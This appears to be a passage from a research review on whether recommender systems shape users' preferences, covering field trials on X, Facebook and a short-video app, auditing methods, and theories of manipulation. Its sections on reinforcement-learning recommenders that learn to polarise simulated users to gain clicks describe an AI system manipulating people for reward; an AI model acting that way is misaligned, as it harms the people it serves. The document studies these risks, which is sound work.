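The method measures group averages and needs no ratings, so it can include lurkers. But Google followed people through cookies, small files that identify a browser, and lost track of anyone who deleted them. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that their results reflected something peculiar to long-lived cookies, because such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicted the changes so well.

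### When the software remembers the test

The post-period is harder to interpret with a personalised recommender, because the same software can recommend different things to two people if it learned different things about them during the test. A remaining gap between the groups could mean that people's interests (μ) changed, that the system's model of them (θ) changed, or both.

The experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* has this problem. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the system gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. Each of these users got at most one boosted video, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

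The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 people, half from each group, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use then stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Only about 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the whole effect came from the extra 16% who received one because of the boost, their late-night use nearly doubled. That is a large effect for one short video, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size.

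Effects that lasted after the boost ended do not show that people had changed. The researchers think the system learned from responses to the celebrity videos to recommend more entertainment. Games, for instance, took up a share of the feed almost 4% larger than in the control group, both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. People also became more likely to play what the system recommended in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching, but they cannot fully exclude a stronger general attachment to the app. Some evidence against general attachment is that people's viewing of live streams, which were not part of the feed experiment, hardly changed.

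One of their supporting results is weak. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose most for people who had previously received a moderate number, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The platform could have separated a change in people from a change in the model by showing both groups the same unpersonalised videos for a few days, or by restoring everyone's model to its state before the campaign. A survey avoids the problem because the recommender does not choose the questions.

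### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) combined random assignment with surveys. In 2023, X let people choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default was an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow.

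The researchers worked without X's involvement and recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% of these users had the algorithmic feed and 24% had the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

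This gave the researchers two experiments, each comparing people who switched feeds with people who didn't. One tested the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, and the other tested the effect of turning it off for the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
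| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on in this table are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching off are. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile of opinion.

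Party identification, hostility between supporters of the two parties, and life satisfaction did not change significantly. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St. Gallen, one of the universities involved, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

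The switch-off comparison included three times as many people as the switch-on comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain why it did not detect an effect. The estimated effect on the index was 0.017, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate should have been near −0.12.

### How a feed can keep working after the switch

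Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people saw and whom they followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (about 27%, compared with 22% in the chronological feed) and of conservative posts (about 17%, compared with 15%).

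The algorithm also affected whom people chose to follow. The researchers checked the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists, an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on following liberal accounts. These choices also changed the chronological feed, which the algorithm does not rank. For people who had switched the algorithm on, that feed would contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than for people who had never switched.

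This could explain the asymmetry. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years may already follow the accounts it promoted, and switching to chronological order does not remove them. The evidence is incomplete because only 556 of the 1,206 people in the switch-on comparison shared their usernames, and the 60% estimate rests on the smaller group who also ran the extension. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow particular accounts, so they cannot say how much of the change in opinion came from following those accounts.

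People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who kept the default. They were slightly older and more educated, for example, and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The switch-on result is therefore a sound estimate for people who had chosen the chronological feed, but a less certain one for everyone else.

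It also does not fully prove a lasting change in what people want. A person who reads about immigration every day may rank it higher because it is on their mind, and rank it lower again a month later. The researchers surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds and did not survey them again afterward. The new follows are the best evidence of a lasting effect, since they continue to affect the feed until the person removes them.

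### What a switch-off test cannot detect

The same reasoning applies to any recommender that people have used for a long time. Suppose readers' interest in cookery was 10 when they joined the bookshop, and two years of recommendations raised it to 15. The shop then turns off recommendations for a random half of these readers. Seven weeks later, both halves still score 15, because people who have learned to cook don't forget how when the recommendations stop. The groups don't differ, although the recommender raised everyone's interest by 50%.

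The test shows only whether removing the recommender now changes people within seven weeks. To measure the full effect, the shop would need to compare recommender users with people who had never used it, for example by randomly assigning new customers to either group on the day they joined.

This limits what we can conclude from a well-known null result. In a study published in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The change altered how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Those participants, like most of the X sample, had already been using an algorithmic feed. The X trial also found no detectable effect from switching the algorithm off, but it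 did find one from switching it on.

Meta's null result is therefore compatible with past shaping by the algorithm. It is equally compatible with no shaping, since Facebook and X differ and nobody has published a comparable switch-on trial for Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues point to studies in which people stopped using Facebook, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. In a 2018 study, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, it reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the researchers' preset significance threshold. These results fit the explanation about followed accounts, although leaving Facebook also changes much else in a person's day.

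In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which reduced misinformation for people who kept the algorithmic feed. If so, the study compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed less misinformation than usual.

Random assignment still worked despite these changes. Both groups were observed over the same weeks, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the chronological feed's effect compared with the algorithm then in use. But the changes limit how far the result applies to Facebook's feed in ordinary times. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could also have altered its algorithm during their trial without telling them. Auditors could reduce this problem by recording what both groups see throughout a trial, or by requiring the company to log every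 change to its ranking.

### Replacing the ranking with a different one

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested new rankings instead of removing an old one. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X and sent the posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add items before they appeared. The trial ran for about six months around the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five rankings:

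- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- One replaced some political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes of each party.
- One replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.
- One added news from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

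Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. All five estimates were reductions, but only two were statistically significant on their own: the ranking that moved outrage down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044).

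The effect on use differed by platform. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The trial found no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between groups or support for political violence.

These results are less secure than those for X's feed. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. But Stray and colleagues cite an earlier ten-day experiment on X, which pushed hostile political posts down the feed and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. That agreement makes it less likely that the result is due to chance.

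The X trial, in which hostility between parties did not change, also presents no real conflict. The reported figures for switching on imply a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations for the trial's combined measure of partisanship and hostility, so an effect of 0.027 could have gone undetected.

The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the rankings might have had larger effects if they had applied there too. If companies used these rankings for everyone, they would also change what people's friends saw and what creators had reason to post. The trial could not measure those collective effects because the people around each participant still used the ordinary feeds.

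### A short session of slanted videos

Liu and colleagues found much less movement in political attitudes. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, participants answered questions about the issue, came back a week later to use the imitation YouTube for about 23 minutes, and then answered the questions again.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy attitudes. Most of the estimated effects on attitudes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so large immediate effects on these two issues are unlikely.

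The fourth experiment gave people no choice of videos. It assigned them a sequence about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, to imitate the "rabbit hole" in which recommendations grow steadily more radical. Across the four experiments, Liu and colleagues found none of the substantial effects that popular accounts of YouTube would predict.

The slanted recommendations were a weak treatment, though. A 12-point rise in one-sided viewing over four choices amounts to about half a video per person, and the 6-point rise among liberals to about a quarter. The videos could persuade, since moderates' attitudes responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative. Changing half a video in one sitting may be too little to shift attitudes, but doing so every evening for a year might be enough. Liu and colleagues say that they cannot rule out effects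 from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

### Displayed ratings and people's own ratings

Older laboratory experiments come closer to tastes in books and films. A bookshop's predicted rating is supposed to help a reader choose a book, but it should not affect the rating they give after finishing it. In the "preference pollution" experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, however, people's own ratings followed artificially raised or lowered predictions. The researchers changed only the predictions, so differences in the items' quality cannot explain the result. According to the same review, displayed predictions can also distort people's economic behaviour.

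It is less clear whether people liked the item more or only reported that they did. Someone who thought a thriller deserved about four stars may give it five after seeing a predicted rating of 4.8, without wanting to read another. A researcher could check by asking for the rating again a month later without showing a prediction, or by letting the person choose between another thriller and a different kind of book.

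Either way, the effect is a problem for metrics built on ratings, because inflated predictions could raise Barrier-to-Exit scores just as more generous reviewing would. The experiments can include people who would not normally leave a rating, because the researcher asks everyone for one. On an ordinary service, a displayed prediction might also influence how much these people enjoy an item, but they would leave no rating to record it.

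### Attitudes, tastes and usage

The trials measured different things, and an effect on one is not evidence of an effect on another.

| Trial | Attitudes | Choices and tastes | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm switched on | Index of political opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations; partisanship did not move | People followed more conservative accounts | Rose |
| X, algorithm switched off | No significant change | No significant change in accounts followed | No significant change |
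| Stray and colleagues | Hostility between parties fell 0.027 standard deviations | No separate test of tastes | Fell on Facebook and Reddit, rose on X |
| Liu and colleagues | Little or no change | More one-sided viewing, as expected from the videos on offer | Changed in a few groups, in both directions |
| Short-video trial | Not measured | Mix of videos changed, but so did the recommendations | Rose 2.18%, and 14.75% late at night |

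Usage is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the weakest evidence about preferences because a person may spend longer on an app that has become better at finding what they already liked. Attitudes are more relevant to preference shaping, but having an opinion about a criminal investigation is different from wanting to see more posts about it. The X trial has the strongest evidence because it found changes in both people's opinions and the accounts they chose to follow.

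None of these field trials tested tastes by offering both groups the same choices after the recommendations ended. For a shop or streaming service, that would be the most direct test of preference shaping. The bookshop could run this test with the 20-book page, without asking customers to rate anything.

### Who could take part

The X trial included lurkers. About 53% of participants posted at least once a week before it began, and the rest posted less often or never. But people had to use X at least several times a month to take part. YouGov contacted 13,265 people, and the researchers screened out 3,434 (26%) as not active enough, who may have included both sporadic users and people who didn't use X at all. In the final sample, 94% used X at least weekly.

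Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among irregular users, who see less of the feed. This is plausible, but their trial could not test it. They did record how often each person posted before the trial, and the anonymised survey data are public, so other researchers could estimate the effects separately for lurkers. With only 1,206 people in the switch-on comparison, the estimate would be imprecise.

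The browser-extension trial lost more people. At least 30% of participants' social media use had to be on a desktop computer, which ruled out anyone who only used a phone. Stray and colleagues estimate that they contacted over 250,000 people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which protects the comparison between rankings, but those who stayed may still differ from those who left.

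In the short-video trial, the researchers sampled people who were active on the trial's first day. Someone who opens the app on two days a year had about a one in 180 chance of qualifying. Even then, the boost could reach them only if they were watching between 1 and 5 a.m.

Liu and colleagues recruited from survey panels instead of a platform's active users, and their site gave everyone a similar session. This kind of experiment can include people who seldom watch YouTube. It measures how they respond to 23 minutes of videos, but not how their usual few visits a year affect them.

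### A trial that would include sporadic users

Any test that recruits people as they visit overrepresents heavy users. The bookshop could avoid this by drawing names from its list of all customers, including those who had not visited for months, and assigning them to a recommender before their next visit. It would then survey all of them, whether or not they came back. A researcher without such a list could start from a random sample of the population and ask people which services they use, however rarely.

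The trial would have to last much longer than seven weeks. A person who visits on two random days a year has about a 75% chance of not visiting in that time. Most sporadic users would therefore never see the new recommender during a short trial, and the trial would find almost no effect on them even if each visit had a large effect.

Researchers should sort people into frequent and sporadic users by their behaviour before the trial, because the recommender can affect how much people use the site. Switching on X's algorithm, for example, made people more likely to keep up their use. If a recommender turns some sporadic users into daily ones, sorting people by their use at the end would count them as frequent users.

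The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a simple two-group comparison needs roughly

people in each group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.12, as on X, would take about 1,100 sporadic users in each group. If the effect on sporadic users is a tenth as large, it would take about 110,000 in each group. Adjusting for people's answers before the trial would reduce both numbers, but a survey company would still struggle to find enough sporadic users to detect the smaller effect.

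A smaller trial could still rule out large effects. With 1,100 people in each group, a result of exactly zero would be consistent with effects of up to about 0.08 standard deviations in either direction. Showing that sporadic users respond differently from frequent ones takes more people. With equal numbers of each, detecting a difference between the two effects requires about four times the total sample needed to detect an overall effect of the same size. Only the companies can easily run trials that large, and they already have customer lists to sample from.

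## What could an auditor learn from the model, its objective and its logs?

A company can learn something about how a recommender might affect people without running a trial. The recommender's logs record what it showed each person and what they did next. With the logs, the model and its training objective, an auditor can forecast how preferences would respond to a new system, work out which items a person could ever see, and check whether changing people would improve the system's score on its objective. None of this requires star ratings, so it could include lurkers. Most published work, however, uses simulated people or public datasets.

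### Forecasting shifts before launch

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating a recommender's effect on preferences before anyone uses it. They start from logs of which items people saw and which they chose, and add an assumption about how people choose, called a choice model. In theirs, the chance of picking an item from a page grows exponentially with its value to the person:

probability of choosing an item ∝ e^(β × value of the item)

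Here β measures how consistently people pick what they value most. A reader who values a thriller at 2 and a cookbook at 1 picks the thriller about 73% of the time if β is 1, and about 98% of the time if β is 4.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the logs. It estimates a person's current preferences from what they have seen and chosen so far. The choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of their next choice, and training brings the predictions closer to the real choices.
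2. Have the new recommender pick the next page for someone in the logs.
3. Simulate which item the person chooses.
4. Add the simulated page and choice to their history, estimate their preferences again, and repeat.

The forecast's reliability depends on how varied the logs are. If the bookshop has only shown cookbooks to people who were already clicking on them, the logs contain no evidence of how anyone else would respond.

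Carroll and colleagues then compare the forecast with a "safe" shift, meaning a change in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful. They take the items a person would choose under the new recommender and value them twice:

distance = sum of (value under the new preferences − value under the safe preferences)

For example, the new recommender might lead a reader to choose ten cookbooks, valuing each at 0.9 when they choose it. If they would have valued each at 0.3 under the safe shift, the distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6.

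The test used simulated people whose true preferences were known, and it compared three recommenders. The first maximised engagement with the next item. The second used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole period. The third did the same but was also rewarded for choices that people would have valued under two safe baselines: their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

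| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with safe baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but the items people chose had no value by their original preferences. Adding the safe baselines prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. These results don't show that real recommenders behave this way. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that people with certain tastes chose more predictably, which the long-term recommender could exploit.

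The table also relies on the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which a real auditor would not know. When the researchers used the trained network instead, its estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but the estimate for any one of them could be badly wrong. For one long-term recommender, the estimated value under random-recommendation preferences was 1.48, while the true value was −1.83. Such forecasts may therefore be more useful for choosing between two recommenders than for certifying that one is safe.

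### Safe compared with what?

The size of a predicted shift depends on the baseline. Suppose a reader's interest in cookery is 10 today, and after a year it would be 15 with the new recommender, 13 with random recommendations and 16 with only the bestseller list. The new recommender then raises interest by 5 compared with today and by 2 compared with random recommendations, but lowers it by 1 compared with the bestseller list.

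In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated users who became more interested in whatever they saw, and found that even a completely random recommender changed these users' preferences. They describe three possible baselines: simulate a different recommender that the designers trust, assume a rule for how preferences develop naturally, or hold preferences fixed. They consider the first the most principled, but someone still has to decide which recommender to trust.

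Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will also flag harmless changes, including some that people wanted. A large distance is therefore a reason to investigate. An auditor who reports results against several baselines at least shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

### Which items could a person come to see?

A reader who never leaves thrillers has no Barrier-to-Exit score. With access to the model, an auditor could instead work out what would make the shop recommend them something else. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) calls an item reachable for a person if some allowed change to their ratings, such as revising old ones or rating new items, would make the system recommend it. The share of unseen items that a person can reach is their "recourse".

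Dean and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a method that describes every book and every reader by a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. For example, a bookshop might describe each book by two numbers, one for thrillers and one for cookery, and have four books that a certain reader hasn't read:

- A spy novel: (1, 0)
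- A new cookbook: (0, 1)
- A culinary mystery: (0.8, 0.8)
- A crime novel with a few recipes: (0.4, 0.4)

The model works out the reader's own numbers from their ratings. If they have rated only one book, with numbers q, and gave it r stars, their numbers are

p = r × q ÷ (|q|² + λ)

Here |q|² is the sum of the squares of the book's numbers, and λ is a setting that limits how much a few ratings can affect the reader's numbers. In this example, λ is 1. A reader who gave four stars to an old thriller with the numbers (1, 0) gets the numbers (2, 0), and the model predicts 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 for the spy novel. If they also rate an old cookbook with the numbers (0, 1), their second number becomes half of that rating.

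| Reader's ratings | Spy novel | Culinary mystery | Crime novel with recipes | New cookbook | Top recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Spy novel |
| Thriller 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Spy novel |
| Thriller 5, cookbook 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Spy novel |
| Thriller 4, cookbook 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Culinary mystery |
| Thriller 1, cookbook 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | New cookbook |

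With one rating, the reader can reach only the spy novel. Changing the rating scales every prediction by the same factor, so the order stays the same and even one star for the thriller leads to another thriller. With two ratings, the reader can reach three of the four books. The fourth, the crime novel, always scores half as much as the culinary mystery, so the shop will not recommend it first until the reader has read the mystery.

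A reader with no ratings has the numbers (0, 0), so every prediction is zero, and the reader has no rating to revise. In practice, models usually add a bonus for books that people generally rate highly, so this reader would get the same well-liked books as every other newcomer. With the bonus, someone with one rating might be able to switch between a few books.

Dean and colleagues also measure difficulty by how much a person's ratings would have to change. The reader who gave the thriller five stars and the cookbook one could reach the culinary mystery by giving the cookbook one more star. To reach the new cookbook, they would have to change each rating by four stars. This measure is much closer to the effort that Barrier-to-Exit is meant to capture, and an auditor can calculate it for someone who has never left a category.

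On a MovieLens dataset of 10,681 films, Dean and colleagues tested models that used between 16 and 512 numbers per film. For people who had seen fewer than 100 films, the test could confirm that about 60% of films were reachable by at least one person under the smallest model, compared with about 99% under the largest ones. The films it could not confirm tended to be less popular. But under a larger model, each person must control more ratings to be guaranteed access to every film. If every film is available to someone, the guarantee holds once a person controls as many sufficiently different ratings as the model has numbers per film. That is 512 ratings in the largest model, while even the frequent reviewers in Rystrøm's Amazon data averaged 43. People with short histories had more recourse under the smaller models.

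Many recommenders include some randomness, so *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) calculates the highest probability a person could achieve for a given recommendation. If the bookshop chose books with probability proportional to e^(predicted rating), the reader who gave one thriller four stars would have about a 6% chance of seeing the new cookbook. Lowering that rating to one star would raise the chance to 19%, still less than the 25% they would have if the shop chose among the four books with equal probability.

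In this approach, a "rating" can also be the share of a video that someone watched, so an auditor could calculate reachability for lurkers. A sporadic user who has watched one video would be in much the same position as the reader with one rating. Reachability measures what users could get the system to recommend, but few people would think to give a thriller they enjoyed one star in order to see a cookbook. It doesn't measure whether recommendations change what people want.

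### Does the objective reward changing people?

Suppose a news service trains its recommender to maximise clicks over 30 articles. A left-leaning reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing only left-wing articles produces 12 clicks. Suppose also that seeing eight right-wing articles would provoke the reader into clicking on 75% of left-wing ones afterwards. Showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing articles would produce 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks. Training the system on total clicks would therefore reward it for starting with right-wing articles, while training it only to get the next click would not.

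Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a simple reinforcement-learning recommender learned to polarise simulated users and then show them articles from their own side. It used about a quarter of its 30 recommendations to find out which side a user was on, and the next quarter mostly to show articles from the opposite side. In the second half, it mostly showed articles from the user's own side. It didn't do this with centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change. A simpler recommender, which picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had worked best, got a similar number of clicks, so the polarising strategy emerged even though there was little to gain from it. The simulation assumed that opposing articles polarise people, so the result is evidence about what such a system can learn,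 not about how real readers respond.

An auditor can also look for an incentive without a simulation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive to control something is possible if the arrows lead from the system's decision to that thing and from there to whatever the system is trained to maximise. For a recommender trained on clicks, the path is

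articles shown → reader's opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking this path by training the recommender on clicks predicted from a separate model of the reader's original opinions. The recommender would then get no reward for changing those opinions.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a problem with this remedy. If the engineers built the click model from data on past readers whose opinions had changed as they read, its predictions already reflect those changes. The recommender might then still gain from influencing people, even though its diagram would look the same. An auditor therefore needs to know how the company trained the click model as well as what the diagram shows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is.

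An auditor who finds an incentive to shape preferences still needs evidence that shaping occurred. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits the incentive only if it has learned to make different recommendations from those it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences. A company could test this by training two copies of its recommender, one on simulated people whose tastes respond to recommendations and one on simulated people whose tastes are fixed. If the copies behaved differently, the system could learn to exploit the incentive. The test would not show whether real people's preferences had changed.

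A recommender can also shape preferences without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues trained recommenders as if preferences had followed one of their baselines, so the systems gained nothing by changing them. Preferences changed more slowly, but they still changed because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw and an accurate recommender kept showing them the same topics. A company that has removed the incentive therefore still has to check how its recommender affects people.

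### Simulated users on a working recommender

Yao and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested a large production recommender that chose from millions of items. They do not name the service. Each simulated user started with one random item, then picked at random from ten recommendations 50 times.

On a popularity ranking from 0 to 100, the starting items averaged about 50, and the first items users picked from the recommendations averaged about 83. When the starting item came from the least popular quarter, which averaged 14, the first pick still averaged about 80. After a single view, the system therefore recommended popular items almost regardless of what the person had watched. This is some of the most direct evidence of what a sporadic user might see.

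After the first step, popularity fell slightly on average, but it rose for 41% of users. For one user in 20, the trend was steep enough to add about 22 points over 50 steps. The users all chose at random, so differences in taste cannot explain why their trends varied.

Yao and colleagues also tested atypical users, including some who strongly avoided popular items. The system only partly responded to this preference, and these users still ended up with items of middling popularity. The researchers argue that auditors should look for bad experiences even if they are rare. For instance, an auditor could check whether a food app would encourage skipping meals for dessert among the few users prone to it.

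Because this recommender did not use explicit feedback, it would give the same recommendations to a lurker and an active rater who watched the same items in the same way, and simulated users can represent both. But like test accounts, the simulated users had tastes that recommendations could not change.

### What logs add for lurkers and sporadic users

Logs record what lurkers watch and skip, so an auditor could forecast their preferences the same way as those of active raters. But if someone finishes political videos out of irritation, the forecast may wrongly show a growing taste for politics. The company could check for such errors by surveying a random sample of lurkers and comparing their answers with the forecasts.

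For sporadic users, logs are much better evidence of exposure than of preferences. If a person opens an app twice a year and sees 20 videos each time, the logs record all 40, but 40 views may not be enough to reveal a change in taste. A forecast of this person's preferences would depend mostly on patterns learned from people who use the app more. If sporadic users respond differently, the forecasts for them could all be wrong in the same way.

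An auditor can still study infrequent users as a group. A year of logs for 100,000 of them records four million displayed videos, enough to measure whether the system shows them more popular, extreme or commercial material than it shows frequent users. If the company had assigned some recommendations at random, the auditor could also measure how the group responded. Logs cannot show what happened to people who stopped visiting, and people who visit without an account may appear as a new person each time.

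### Should companies audit themselves?

Companies have the best data for all of these inspections. Their engineers know how they built the system and can test a new version before launch, when it is still easy to change. They can also inspect it without sharing people's viewing histories with outsiders. Some companies have acted on their own research, as Google did when it reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages. But Google had a commercial reason to act, because people who learn to ignore ads stop clicking on them.

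A company has a reason not to publish findings that would cost it money or invite lawsuits. If it ran ten audits and released only the six with reassuring results, the overall picture would be false even if every published number were accurate. It could also be selective about baselines. In the cookery example, it could calculate all three effects and report only the comparison with the bestseller list, which makes its recommender appear to reduce people's interest. Outsiders also can't repeat a test like the one Yao and colleagues ran unless they know which system was tested.

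A better safeguard would be to have an outside auditor, rather than the company, choose the baseline, the groups of users and the calculations in advance. The company could then run the calculations on its own data and servers, but it would have to agree, or be required by law, to release the results whatever they were.

The auditor could check that the logs are complete by recording every video a test account receives, then asking the company for that account's log. If the company had removed a random 1% of videos from the log, comparing 200 recorded videos against it would reveal at least one gap about 87% of the time. A company that recognised the test accounts could provide complete logs for them and alter everyone else's, so the auditor should also recruit real people, including lurkers and sporadic users, to record their own feeds.

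## When is shaping preferences wrong, and does it matter that a person gave no feedback?

Complete logs and a well-run experiment could show that a recommender changed what people want, but not that the change was wrong. Suppose someone opens a short-video app a few evenings a month to watch football highlights, and never likes, comments or taps "Not Interested". Over a year, betting videos rise from 2% of their feed to 30%. By the end, they search for betting tips and bet most weekends. Suppose the evidence also proves that the feed caused the new interest.

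This is preference shaping. Whether it is also manipulation depends on the test, and each test calls for different evidence.

| Test | The change is suspect if | What an auditor would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Making viewers keener on betting raises the system's score in training | The training objective, the period it covers and the training data |
| Intent | The betting videos served an objective and did not appear by chance | Whether recommendations adapt when simulated viewers respond differently |
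| Covertness | The viewer did not know how the feed was influencing them | What viewers understand about the feed |
| Harm | The viewer is worse off than they would have been | Money, time and well-being, compared with similar people who had another feed |
| Autonomy | The feed controlled the viewer's choices without their meaningful consent | What the company disclosed, what alternatives people had, and how free they felt |
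| Meta-preferences | The viewer did not want to become keen on betting | The viewer's own wishes, before and after the change |

Carroll and colleagues identify incentive, intent, covertness and harm as the four elements of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They find difficulties with building any of the four into a definition.

### Incentive, intent and carelessness

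If betting fans watch for longer, training a recommender to maximise watch time over months gives it an incentive to create more of them. But a system can have an incentive to shape preferences without acting on it, or shape them without having one. Carroll and colleagues also note that a system has little incentive to change people it can barely affect. Occasional viewers may be among these people, but if the company trains one model on everybody's data, a strategy that increases watch time among nightly viewers could also reach someone who visits rarely.

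Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" when its behaviour is consistent with planning towards some objective. They don't claim that software has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way. Requiring intent rules out accidents, such as a betting video that the app picked at random to test whether the viewer would watch it.

Requiring intent for manipulation may also rule out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, considers an algorithm that tries out versions of an app and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or engagement. The algorithm could end up influencing people in ways we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers would accept that this isn't manipulation, because nobody intended it. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence where the influencer doesn't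 care whether it shows people good reasons to do what the influencer wants. On a related view, designers are to blame if they took too little care to prevent manipulative influence.

Carelessness is also easier to investigate than the inner workings of a neural network. An auditor could ask whether the company checked for drift towards gambling before it launched the recommender, and what it did about the results. If the company never checked, not having planned the outcome would be a poor excuse.

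### Hidden, misleading or harmful influence

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people usually notice and still consider manipulative. Similarly, if the app with the betting feed displayed a notice saying "We show you betting videos because they keep people watching", the influence would no longer be hidden, but few people would think the notice was enough to rule out manipulation.

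Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking viewers whether the feed made them keener on betting may prompt them to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the feed works. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead. For instance, an auditor could ask viewers to predict what the app will show them next.

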